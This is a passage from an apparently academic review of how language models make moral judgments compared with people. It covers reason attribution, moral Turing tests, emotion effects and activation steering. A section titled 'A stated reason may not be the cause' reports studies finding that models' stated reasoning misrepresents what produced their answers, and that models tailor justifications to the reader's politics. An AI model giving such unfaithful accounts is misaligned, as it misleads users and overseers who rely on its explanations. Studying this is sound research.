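Shrinking a model's ratings can correct for exaggeration, as with GPT-5's ratings of short scenarios, but it can't fix these motive ratings. Suppose a researcher replaces each of a model's ratings x with

a + b × x

and chooses a and b to bring the model closer to people. Subtracting one rating from another removes a, so the correction multiplies every change in the table by b. To match people's change in character ratings, GPT-4o needs b = 1.23 / 2.27, or about 0.54. Its change in the wish to help then falls from 2.60 to 1.41, which is still far from −0.01. Only a b of almost zero would remove that change, and it would also flatten every other difference in GPT-4o's ratings. No positive b can turn its slight fall in hostility into a rise.

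The models' motive ratings also related differently to their character ratings than people's did. Among people, each extra point of hostility went with a character rating about 0.14 points lower, after adjustment for the other motives and the version of the story. For most models, the change was between −0.07 and +0.01 points. The difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini (p = 0.051). This evidence is weaker than the table's because many of the models' ratings are at the top of the scale, which distorts such coefficients. Wu and Dreher also point out that respondents rated motives and character together, so the figures don't show that anyone inferred a motive first and used it to judge character.

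It is unclear why the models differ. One possibility is that a model rates a person mostly on a single scale from good to bad, so a commendable act raises its ratings of every good motive and lowers its ratings of every bad one. DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b fit that description exactly. Another possibility is that models give too little weight to loyalty, as Kirgis found, which would give them less reason to suspect a whistleblower of malice. A single story about a hospital isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

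### Reasons for 500 verdicts

The whistleblower study covered Dr Bauer's motives but not the judges' reasons for their own verdicts. Machidon and colleagues collected such reasons in the study where three leading models matched the human majority on nearly nine items in ten. They took 100 items from each of the five parts of ETHICS, a widely used set of moral test questions. The parts cover everyday wrongs, excuses for not doing a duty, claims about what someone deserves, comparisons of overall welfare, and character traits. For the first three, annotators and models chose their reasons from fixed lists. For the other two, the researchers collected free-text reasons but have not yet analyzed them.

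For everyday wrongs, the list had ten principles, including avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises. Harm was the most common reason for both people (41.3% of their choices) and the leading models (34.7%). The models cited respect more often than people did (25.7% against 18.4%), while people more often cited truthfulness and promises. On claims about what someone deserves, people chose "deserved" 52.0% of the time and "not deserved" 37.3%, while the leading models chose "deserved" 44.0% of the time and "not deserved" 46.0%.

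People and models differed most over excuses. In one item, someone asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and model rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators classified it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, and all the models as morally wrong. Across the whole set, "irrelevant" was people's most common choice (37.9%), while the leading models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. When people named a principle in these cases, they most often named promise-keeping (26.9%), which the models chose much less often.

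The form allowed only one classification, which might explain the toll-booth answers, since stealing a car is both wrong and irrelevant to the toll. It doesn't explain the answers to another item, in which someone refuses to walk the dog because they walked him yesterday. All the annotators called this excuse irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong.

People don't agree much with one another on reasons either. When judges could choose several reasons from a list, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of reasons two judges had in common by the number that at least one of them chose. If one judge picks harm and respect and the other picks harm and honesty, the overlap is 1/3. When judges could choose only one reason, the researchers used the proportion of answers that matched.

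| Field | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday wrongs, principles | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Excuses, principles | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Excuses, classification | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Desert, reason | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

A model's reasons therefore match a person's less well than another person's do, by 0.03 to 0.10. The paper's title, *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, suggests a larger difference. But the models closely resemble one another, so they tend to differ from people in the same direction, and combining several models won't cancel out those differences. The human figures come from only five annotators with a broadly Central European background, so a preference for "irrelevant" could partly be their habit.

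Agreement on verdicts did not reliably predict agreement on reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the human majority verdict almost equally often, at 88.9% and 88.7%, but Gemini's distribution of reasons was much further from people's than Claude's was.

### Finding out what matters in a case

Before giving a reason, a judge has to notice which facts call for one. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five parts:

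- identifying the morally relevant features of a case;
- weighing their importance;
- explaining why each one matters;
- combining these reasons into a verdict;
- recognizing what further information would help.

They had six models and a group of lay people do all five for 12 published scenarios. A further 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without the researchers setting any answer as correct. The researchers gave each model a score β, with the human answers fixed at 0, such that

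P(an assessor prefers the model's answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β))

On these scenarios, no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five parts, and every model did significantly better on at least one.

Published scenarios often make the morally relevant facts easier to pick out. They use loaded verbs like "steal" and, as the 2025 version of *Discerning What Matters* notes, leave out irrelevant details and end with a forced choice. The paper's second experiment used 12 stories from an unpublished collection, with the loaded language removed and the relevant facts placed among irrelevant ones. The models did worse on the first task this time. The table converts the published scores into the chance that an assessor preferred the model's answer to the human one.

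| Model | Relevant features, published scenarios | Relevant features, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no reliable difference |
| o1 | 56% | no reliable difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no reliable difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no reliable difference | no reliable difference |

Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features in the new scenarios. No model differed reliably from people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a clear conclusion. Gemini was better than people at identifying missing information. This suggests that some models have more trouble selecting the facts than reasoning from them, a difference that studies of ready-made scenarios would miss.

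However, Kilov and colleagues compared each model's first answer with the best of four to six human answers they collected for each published scenario. They selected human answers for the new scenarios in the same way. This makes the models' success in the first experiment more impressive than it looks and their failure in the second less damaging, since an average person might also have done worse than the selected answers.

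The two experiments also used different stories and different assessors, mostly North American in the first and mostly British in the second. Using the same stories with and without highlighting would isolate the effect of highlighting. There is also some doubt about the measure, because assessors did not reliably prefer the answers of professional moral philosophers to those of lay people. The philosophers may have been no better at these tasks, or assessors may have been unable to recognize better answers or may have responded to style.

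Few researchers test these abilities. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 23 examined whether models could weigh the relevant features of a case, and only three examined whether models could detect when more information was needed. They judged that just one paper gave models a raw stream of information from which to extract the moral details. By contrast, 52 compared models' judgments with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' answers.

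### Principles that don't predict verdicts

If a model's stated principles guide its verdicts, the verdicts should be predictable from them. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tested this in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), using the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and a set of 68 short descriptions of violations like those Kirgis used. Someone who calls unfairness highly relevant to right and wrong but says that copying in an exam is "not at all wrong" contradicts themselves, and the researchers call this contradiction hypocrisy.

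GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, were reasonably consistent within the questionnaire and within their judgments of the violations, but their questionnaire answers were not consistent with those judgments. People's answers do tend to fit their judgments. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 gave no valid results.

"Hypocrisy" may be the wrong word for this, and Nunes and colleagues themselves doubt that the models deceive anyone. In people, the link between principles and verdicts appears partly in how individuals differ. For example, those who care most about fairness condemn cheating most. Repeated answers from one model, however, do not come from individuals with stable values, so a missing correlation among them would not prove that the model contradicts itself. It would be a clearer sign of contradiction if a model consistently ranked fairness first but gave cheating a low average rating for wrongness.

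A model can change the kind of reason it gives without contradicting itself. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) covers more than 600 trolley problems and reports that advanced models gave more duty-based reasons when the two options were balanced and more outcome-based reasons when they were not. People might do the same, since outcomes can't settle a choice between equally bad options.

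*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) looks for contradictions within a single answer. The team collected over 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas, then had another model sort the reasons into the six stages of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% of the responses in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. The choices mostly fit the reasons, but some models, including Llama 4 Scout and gpt-oss-120b, paired high-stage reasons with choices that Kasat and colleagues consider more typical of lower stages.

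That mismatch is weak evidence of incoherence. In Kohlberg's theory, the stage depends on why someone makes a choice, so people at very different stages can make the same one. A man might steal a drug to save his wife because he fears her family's anger or because he believes that life matters more than property. The high proportion of lofty reasons is more informative, because it suggests that models have learned a particular way of defending moral choices, whatever leads them to those choices.

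### A stated reason may not be the cause

All these comparisons use reasons or ratings that a model produces on request. An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. Suppose every sample question in a prompt has "A" as the correct answer, and this pattern leads a model to choose "A" for a new dilemma. If the model then cites the victim's suffering as its reason, the explanation may be sensible but unfaithful.

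Kasat and colleagues cite two studies of this problem that aren't limited to moral tasks. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that the step-by-step explanations models write can systematically misrepresent what caused their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, which reason at length before answering, also routinely produced reasoning that didn't reflect how they reached their answers.

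There is good reason to expect the same with moral questions. Oh and Demberg changed models' choices in self-driving car dilemmas by relabeling the options, and an explanation that mentions only the number of lives would leave out that influence. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) describes a finding by Simmons that models adjust their moral justifications to the political identity mentioned in the prompt. Such justifications may depend more on the expected reader than on the case. According to *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the general worry that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments.

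People's explanations can misstate the reasons for their judgments too. Some of Wheatley and Haidt's hypnotized participants justified condemning a blameless character by saying the character was "up to no good", but if the experiment worked as intended, the hypnotic suggestion had produced the judgment. Other disgust effects have since failed to replicate, so it is uncertain how often this happens. Moral dumbfounding also suggests that the reasons people give are not always the ones that led to their judgments.

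In the study of 500 items, therefore, neither the human annotators' choices nor the models' directly show how they judged. McHugh and colleagues' objection to lists of reasons in research on dumbfounding applies here too. The study can show a difference in how people and models defend their verdicts, but not in how they reach them.

Researchers could also hold models to McHugh's stricter criterion by checking whether they apply the same reason to other cases. A model that rejects the toll-booth excuse because the driver stole the car should respond differently to "No because my brother lent me this car." If it rejects that excuse just as firmly, the theft was not necessary for its verdict. The theft might still have been one of two sufficient grounds, so a good test would vary several facts, separately and in combination. Of the papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 28 tested whether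 a model's verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, but none checked whether the verdicts were based on the model's justifications.

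## How people rate moral answers written by models

In several studies, people judged moral answers without knowing that a model had written some of them, and they often liked the model's answers at least as much as a person's. Readers may find a model's reasons convincing even if those reasons did not produce its verdict.

### The moral Turing test

In the test that Alan Turing proposed for machine intelligence, a judge questions a person and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser suggested a version limited to moral questions. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) explains that a machine that passed this moral Turing test would count as morally intelligent under some definitions.

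A machine could fail the test by giving better answers than people do, because a judge might recognize it by its unusually fair and thorough answers. Allen and his colleagues therefore also proposed a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if the judge rates its answers at least as moral as the person's.

Both versions test only a machine's answers, so a skilled liar with no moral commitments could pass either. The result of the comparative version also depends on the human competitor. A hurried student is easier to beat than a professional ethicist, and researchers have tried both.

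### GPT-4 against undergraduates

Aharoni and colleagues used ten short descriptions of bad behavior. Five described moral wrongs, such as robbing a passerby at gunpoint, and five described breaches of social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain why each act was or wasn't wrong, and kept the best answer for each act. They asked GPT-4 the same question with a limit of 600 characters, and kept its first answer. They then corrected grammar and removed phrases like "in my opinion", which appeared at the start of almost every GPT-4 answer.

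The student and GPT-4 both condemned the robbery. The student wrote that the man had hurt an innocent, hard-working person to feed his addiction. GPT-4 wrote that he had violated the passerby's right to safety and autonomy, and that spending the money on drugs would prolong a cycle of addiction and harm.

The 286 US adults in the final sample read all ten pairs. They compared the answers in each pair on ten qualities, such as which was more intelligent and which they agreed with more, and could say they had no preference. Only seven of them later guessed, without a hint, that some of the answers came from a machine.

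A reader's score for each quality was the number of pairs in which they chose the student's answer minus the number in which they chose GPT-4's. The median was −3 for intelligence, −2 for rationality and agreement, and −1 for trustworthiness, virtue, fairness and being the better person. Readers had no reliable preference on compassion, emotionality or bias. They preferred GPT-4's answers more strongly for the moral wrongs than for the breaches of convention.

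For the average of all ten qualities, the median was −1.4, and Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect (r = −0.64). This r is not a correlation between two sets of ratings. It comes from dividing a test statistic by the square root of the number of readers:

r = z / √N = −10.88 / √286 ≈ −0.64

It mainly indicates how consistently readers preferred GPT-4, not how strongly each reader did. The preference was widespread but mild. A reader who always had a preference would score −1.4 by choosing GPT-4 in an average of 5.7 pairs out of ten and the student in 4.3.

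The researchers then told readers that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked them to identify it. Readers were right about 71% of the time on average, ranging from 82% for a story about trying on a shirt in a store to 58% for one about setting a fire. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. The results cover only one answer per story, and readers could not ask follow-up questions. The researchers also did not tell GPT-4 to imitate a person, and they note that instructing it to write like a typical person might have made it harder to detect.

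### Was it the style?

When asked how they had recognized the machine's answers, 70% of readers mentioned word choice and 70% mentioned length. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters, and the students' averaged 324. These features may also have made GPT-4 seem wiser than it was. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the preference to style.

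The original experiment can't rule this out, because the answers differed in both style and content. "Violation of the right to personal autonomy" sounds more educated than "hurt an innocent man", but it also describes a different wrong. Aharoni and colleagues accept that the two are hard to separate and suggest repeating the test with answers of matched length. A better test would have one writer put both answers into the same plain prose. If readers still preferred GPT-4's answers, the reasons it gave would be the more likely cause.

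### GPT-4o against a professional ethicist

In 2025 Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and two colleagues published a more demanding comparison of models with people. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* describes two experiments. In the first, 501 US adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people. They found the model's explanations slightly more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with them slightly more often.

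The second experiment used 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, an advice column that the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah writes for the *New York Times*. Nine hundred people rated his advice and GPT-4o's. They judged GPT-4o's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the two did not differ significantly on nuance. GPT-4o used more moral and positive language than Appiah, which could explain part of its advantage, though not all of it according to The Decoder.

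Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, point out that some of those columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training ended. Their study used 20 columns published after the release of the GPT-4 version they tested. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to reduce the effect of differences in style.

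Readers who didn't know the source rated GPT-4's advice 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, a negligible difference (d = 0.08, 95% CI −0.16 to 0.30). When other readers saw both pieces of advice and had to choose the more useful one, they chose GPT-4's 57% of the time. That margin is narrower than one might expect from GPT-4o's wins, which would fit the claim about style, but the two studies also used different models, columns and questions.

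The readers in this first part of the study included 69 MBA students and 17 ethics experts (academics and clergy). Among those who made a direct choice, the experts picked GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time and the students 51.3%. Neither figure differed reliably from an even split. Only 11 experts made such choices, so their result is compatible with a clear preference for either GPT-4's advice or Appiah's, and it doesn't establish that experts consider the two equal.

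The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that a crowd's ratings can settle the matter. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, he argues that someone reading quickly may have trouble accepting an answer that Appiah reached after long thought. His objection is a good reason not to call the models moral experts, but it is less of a problem for the narrower finding that ordinary readers like what the models write. Terwiesch, one of the researchers, concedes in the same article that the appeal of a model's advice is hard to separate from its delivery.

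### What readers do when they suspect a machine

The people who had preferred GPT-4's answers to the students' were not very willing to seek moral advice from a chatbot. Aharoni and colleagues asked them to rate their willingness from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), and the average was 2.38. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for reluctance to rely on a machine that performs as well as a person.

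Meincke and colleagues randomly divided 642 people into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. The second group read both pieces of advice with their sources labeled and chose the more useful one. The third did the same without the labels.

| Group | Chose AI |
|---|---|
| Dilemma only | 27.4% |
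| Both pieces of advice, labeled | 46.8% |
| Both pieces of advice, unlabeled | 53.7% |

The rise from 27% to 47% may be partly due to a change in the question, as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge. The first figure comes from asking whose advice people would prefer to get, and the second from asking which advice was more useful. The rise alone therefore doesn't show that reading good advice overcame people's reluctance. The last two rows are a fair comparison because both groups answered the same question about the same texts. Labels lowered GPT-4's percentage by about seven points.

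In *A moral Turing test*, Basile Garcia and colleagues collected yes-or-no verdicts with written justifications on 60 of Greene's scenarios from 30 people and two GPT-3.5 models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Then 153 new participants, most of them in the UK, each read about 45 of these answers. For each answer, they guessed whether a person or an AI had written it and said whether they agreed with the verdict and with the justification. They earned a small bonus for each correct guess.

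Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time in the set with the older model and 71% in the set with the newer one. On personal dilemmas such as the footbridge case, they agreed more with the models' answers than with people's (d = 0.49), though in separate analyses of the two sets, only the newer model had a reliable advantage. On non-moral questions, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer, they agreed more with people's answers (d = 0.58).

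Readers agreed less with answers they attributed to AI than with answers they attributed to people. This held for non-moral questions (d = 0.67), impersonal dilemmas (d = 0.31) and personal dilemmas (d = 0.50).

Readers can prefer models' answers to personal dilemmas and still agree less with the answers they think models wrote. An example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose a reader judges 100 answers by people and 100 by a model, and guesses the source correctly 70% of the time. The table shows how many answers the reader agrees with.

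| | Reader guesses "human" | Reader guesses "AI" | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 46 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 56 of 100 |
| Written by the model | 26 of 30 | 38 of 70 | 64 of 100 |
| All | 72 of 100 | 48 of 100 | |

Readers agree with more of the model's answers than of the human ones, but they attribute many of the model's best answers to people and some of the worst human answers to AI.

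Garcia and colleagues interpret this pattern as a bias against AI, perhaps a form of favoritism toward one's own group. But they didn't control what readers believed about who wrote each answer. A reader may dislike an answer first and then conclude from its faults that a machine wrote it. Meincke and colleagues' study of labeled advice provides better evidence that beliefs about the source affect evaluations, because they randomly assigned who saw the labels. Their results also suggest that the label alone has a modest effect.

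### The words that gave the models away

Readers tended to attribute an answer to a person if it was short, had typos or used the first person. These are reasonable clues, since the models wrote longer answers and made few spelling mistakes. To find out which words mattered, Garcia and colleagues trained a classifier to predict readers' guesses from the text. "Appropriate" was a strong sign of AI, because the models often repeated the scenarios' question of whether it is appropriate to do something. Words that introduce an argument, such as "additionally" and "reason", also made readers suspect a machine.

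The researchers then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the older model's answers in under 120 characters, with occasional misspellings, and showed them to 77 more people. On personal dilemmas, correct guesses fell below 60% but stayed above chance. Words about sacrifice and saving lives now made readers suspect AI. Neither model was more willing than people to approve of sacrifices to save lives, but readers seem to have expected AI to decide by the number of lives saved.

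In the original answers, words such as "lives" and "save" were also associated with disagreement. Those words appear mostly in answers to personal dilemmas, where both people and models approve of the proposed act least often, so the association doesn't show that readers reject reasoning about saving lives.

The rewritten answers provide limited evidence about whether style explains the models' popularity. Readers showed no preference between them and people's answers, and Garcia and colleagues take this as a sign that linguistic quality affects how acceptable a moral judgment seems. But readers hadn't reliably preferred the older model's original answers either, so there was little preference to remove. Cutting an argument to 120 characters also removes some of its content. In the original answers, length and typos did not predict agreement.

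These experiments used models ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which was released in 2024. Even the two studies published in 2026 used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Garcia and colleagues note that models' moral justifications have since improved substantially, and call for new tests of both detection and bias. They expect the bias finding to hold up longer because it depends on how readers see machines rather than on a particular model's output. That is plausible, but attitudes may also change as people get used to asking chatbots for advice.

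### Accepting an answer is not the same as being predicted

These studies give good evidence that readers accept moral answers written by models, at least when they don't know the source. The experiments didn't test whether the models can predict what those readers think.

In the robbery example, the student and GPT-4 reached the same verdict, so a reader who preferred GPT-4's answer preferred its explanation. We can't tell from that preference how wrong the reader considers the robbery, or whether GPT-4 could have predicted that judgment. The reader might rate a milder offense, such as eating in the boss's office, at −1 on the rating studies' scale from −4 to 4, while the model rates it at −3. The reader could still find the model's explanation more intelligent than the student's.

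Agreement with a model's answer is also weak evidence that the model predicted readers' judgments when the answer may have changed those judgments. Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave inconsistent advice about sacrificing one person to save five, and that the advice still influenced users' judgments. A model can therefore gain agreement for either verdict without having predicted what people thought beforehand.

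Garcia and colleagues came closest to testing prediction, because their readers said whether they agreed with a yes-or-no verdict. But readers saw the justification along with the verdict, and the researchers averaged agreement with the two into a single score. A direct test would ask readers for their own verdicts first, have the model predict them, and then show readers the model's explanation. Comparing the predictions with the readers' initial verdicts would measure the model's accuracy, and any change in those verdicts after reading the explanation would measure its persuasiveness.

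## Emotion in the scenario and inside the model

A model can write a compassionate answer even if emotion had no influence on its verdict. To test for such an influence, researchers have to change the feelings in a scenario, or something inside the model that corresponds to a feeling, and see whether the verdict changes.

### How feelings get into a text predictor

A text predictor can learn that words like "disgusting" and "heartless" tend to appear near statements of blame, whether or not it feels anything. Representing people's feelings should also help it predict what they will write or do next. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) point out that a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one, and that a desperate character in a story makes different choices from a calm one.

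The simplest way to test whether a model has learned a link between emotion and moral judgment is to change the emotion that a scenario attributes to someone in it. This differs from changing the judge's own mood, as psychologists did with bitter drinks and comedy clips.

### Twelve emotions added to the same acts

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) started with 4,678 one-line situations from the forum Am I the Asshole, chosen because people don't widely agree about them. For each one, GPT-5.1 picked a positive emotion (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and a negative one (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). It then added each emotion to the situation using one of four templates: "Feeling joy, I…", "Out of joy, I…", "In my joy, I…" or an adverb such as "proudly". The act stayed the same, and the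 new versions gave no reason for the feeling. For example, a parent who cuts a teenage daughter off from the internet does so "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other.

Seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, rated the original and both new versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The shift is an emotional version's rating minus the original's.

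The models also rated 1,008 claims from the justice questions in the ETHICS test. The claims come in groups of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable, that differ by only a few words. In one group, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it's the couple's anniversary, but not because the speaker cheated on him. The researchers gave all four claims in a group the same pair of emotions, which let them check whether an emotion reversed how the models ranked the reasonable and unreasonable claims.

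| Model | Shift, positive emotion | Shift, negative emotion | Order reversed, positive | Order reversed, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% | 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% | 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% | 4% |

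The table shows shifts for the forum situations and reversals for the justice claims. Small models were generally the most affected. Saim and Jiang write that positive emotions raise acceptability and negative ones lower it, but only four of the seven models showed both effects on the forum situations.

The reversal rates may be too high. The researchers' formula counts a reversal whenever the higher-scoring pair of claims changes, even if the model had the order wrong at first and the emotion corrected it. The study also didn't test a neutral addition, such as "On Tuesday, I…", so it is hard to tell whether GPT-5.1's 3–4% reversal rate reflects emotion or just the small changes that any rewording might cause.

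The rating instructions are a bigger problem. The model received all three versions together, with instructions to consider how much the acceptability changes when emotions are added, which implies that emotions ought to matter. It was also instructed to rate each version independently, but showing each version in a separate chat would achieve that better.

Averaging over all the positive or negative emotions hides large differences between them. Compassion raised ratings the most, while anger and disgust lowered them. Remorse raised ratings even though it is unpleasant, and relief often lowered them. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows that the narrator recognizes a wrong, whereas relief implies that the narrator had something to worry about. When they left out these two emotions, GPT-5.1's average shifts roughly doubled, to +0.23 and −0.47. GPT-5.1 is therefore less indifferent to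 emotion than the table suggests. (Comparisons between emotions are rough, because GPT-5.1 chose emotions to suit each situation, so remorse and anger went with different acts.)

### Do people respond differently?

Saim and Jiang also had four people rate 100 of the forum situations in all three versions. The average rating was 3.82 for the originals, 4.02 with a positive emotion and 4.07 with a negative one. They conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts seen in models, and call the difference an alignment gap.

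Four people are too few to support this. Their average shifts for negative emotions were −0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85. Treating them as a random sample gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.5 to +1.0 for the average person's shift. A drop as large as Qwen-3-8B's is therefore very unlikely, but GPT-5.1's −0.24 is within that range. For positive emotions, the four people's average shift of +0.20 was close to GPT-5.1's +0.12.

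Remorse also raised acceptability ratings for people and all four models, while pride tended to lower them for people and most models. People and models differed most clearly on anger and disgust, which consistently lowered the models' ratings but had no consistent effect on people's.

A shift isn't necessarily a mistake, because the feeling is evidence about the person's attitude. A parent who takes away a daughter's internet access with sadness may be acting reluctantly for her sake, while one who does it with joy may enjoy controlling her. A sensible judge might take that into account. This defense is weaker for the justice claims, because being angry doesn't make someone less entitled to an anniversary dinner. Yet anger lowered Qwen-3-30B's ratings of reasonable claims by about two points.

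Saim and Jiang interpret their results through affect-as-information theory, which holds that people use their own feelings as a cue to how good or bad something is. Their experiment doesn't test this theory, because the feeling belongs to the narrator, not the judge. They also note an apparent conflict with Sachdeva and van Nuenen's study of Reddit disputes, in which models overlooked emotional cues that people relied on. Both results could be right, since a feeling named at the start of a one-line story is harder to miss than one implied in a long post.

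### Reported outrage and costly punishment

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, came closer to the judge's own feelings by asking models to report them during a game. In each of 60 rounds, one player divides 30 points with another and keeps 15 to 20. An observer, who has 10 points, can give up a stated number of them, from 0 to 9, to reduce the first player's earnings to zero. Before deciding, the observer rates the pleasantness and intensity of their feeling about the split, each from −100 to 100.

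The observers were 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four models, which the researchers tested in mid-2025. Each model played 1,017 different observers, each with the age, gender and questionnaire scores of one human participant.

The models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as punishment became more expensive. The models' punishment rates jumped as soon as the split was 16 to 14 and then stayed high, and cost generally made less difference to them. GPT-3.5 punished more when punishment cost more. The models' weak sensitivity to cost is unsurprising, since they have no use for points. People could keep the money they earned, although at 0.01 yuan per point they also had little at stake.

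Reported feelings were also more closely linked to punishment in three of the four models than in people. Among unfair splits, after adjustment for cost, the correlation between pleasantness and punishment was −0.19 for people, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for OpenAI's o3-mini. GPT-3.5's was weaker, at −0.10. These correlations can't show that the feeling led to the punishment, because a more unequal split could produce both.

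The researchers therefore ran the game again without asking about feelings. Asking increased punishment by about as much in o3-mini as in people, and by more in the other three models. Liu and colleagues call this the first causal evidence that emotion guides moral decisions in language models, and argue that the link can't be merely a pattern inherited from training text.

The experiment shows that asking a model about its feelings causes it to punish more, but not that an emotional state inside the model is responsible. Once the model has rated its feeling at, say, −80, that rating becomes part of the text it continues. In human writing, people who say they are outraged often go on to punish someone, so a text predictor could easily have learned to follow stated outrage with punishment.

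Any extra question before the decision might have a similar effect. The researchers had a good control for this, in which participants solved simple sums and reported the answers on the same kind of grid, but they used it only with people. The sums didn't increase punishment. But the direct comparison between people who reported feelings and people who did sums appears to treat 1,420 decisions by 142 people as independent, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

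### Reading internal activity and changing it

To find out whether anything like outrage comes between the unfair split and the punishment, researchers have to look inside the model. At each stage of processing, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called its activations. To find a concept such as anger, researchers can average the activations for texts that involve anger and subtract the average for texts that don't:

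v = (average h for angry texts) − (average h for other texts)

Here h is the list of activations for one text, and v is a direction that corresponds to anger. Probing means reading the concept from the activations for a new text, for instance by measuring how far they lie along the direction, as Schramowski and colleagues did with BERT's moral direction. Steering means changing the activations while the model is running:

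h′ = h + α × v

A positive α strengthens the concept, and a negative α suppresses it.

Only steering can show that a direction in the model's activations affects its verdict. Activations may reveal that a scenario mentions a dog, for example, even if the dog has no effect on the verdict. If adding the dog direction changes the verdict and an equally large push in a random direction doesn't, then the dog direction can influence the verdict. This doesn't show how much the direction contributes without steering, because steering may push activations further than ordinary text would.

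*Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade, et al., 2025) examines how models infer what someone in a situation feels. According to appraisal theory, people infer emotions from features of the situation, such as whether the person brought it about. The researchers found directions in the models' activations that correspond to such features. When they strengthened the direction for the person's own agency, the inferred emotion changed from sadness to guilt. This is relevant to moral judgment because blame also depends on who caused the harm, but the experiment measured the model's choice of emotion word rather than its moral verdict.

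Emotion may also affect a model's tone more than its judgment. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) cites two studies in which changing a model's emotion representations altered the emotion it expressed but not the meaning of what it wrote. If that also holds for moral answers, the same change might make a model condemn an act more angrily without rating it any worse.

### Moral categories before post-training

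In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Yi and colleagues looked inside seven open models for directions that correspond to the moral foundations of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They examined two versions of each model, one trained only to predict text and one with post-training. They built each direction from about 200 short scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labeled by moral foundation.

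In all seven text predictors, the direction for each moral foundation distinguished posts about that foundation from other posts, so models make at least some moral distinctions before post-training. Post-training strengthened some distinctions and weakened others, depending on the model.

The separation was modest, however. The researchers report that a post about a foundation outscored another post more than 55% of the time in every case, compared with 50% for guessing. They took each result from the processing stage where the direction worked best, which makes the separation look somewhat stronger. The direction for loyalty tended to be the weakest. This fits Kirgis's finding that models' ratings differ most from people's on loyalty, although the two studies used different sets of models.

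Steering worked more consistently. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering toward a foundation steadily raised its score on a moral questionnaire, and steering away lowered it. The directions therefore influence the principles a model endorses. Their influence on verdicts about particular acts is less certain, since Nunes and colleagues found that GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's questionnaire answers were not consistent with their verdicts.

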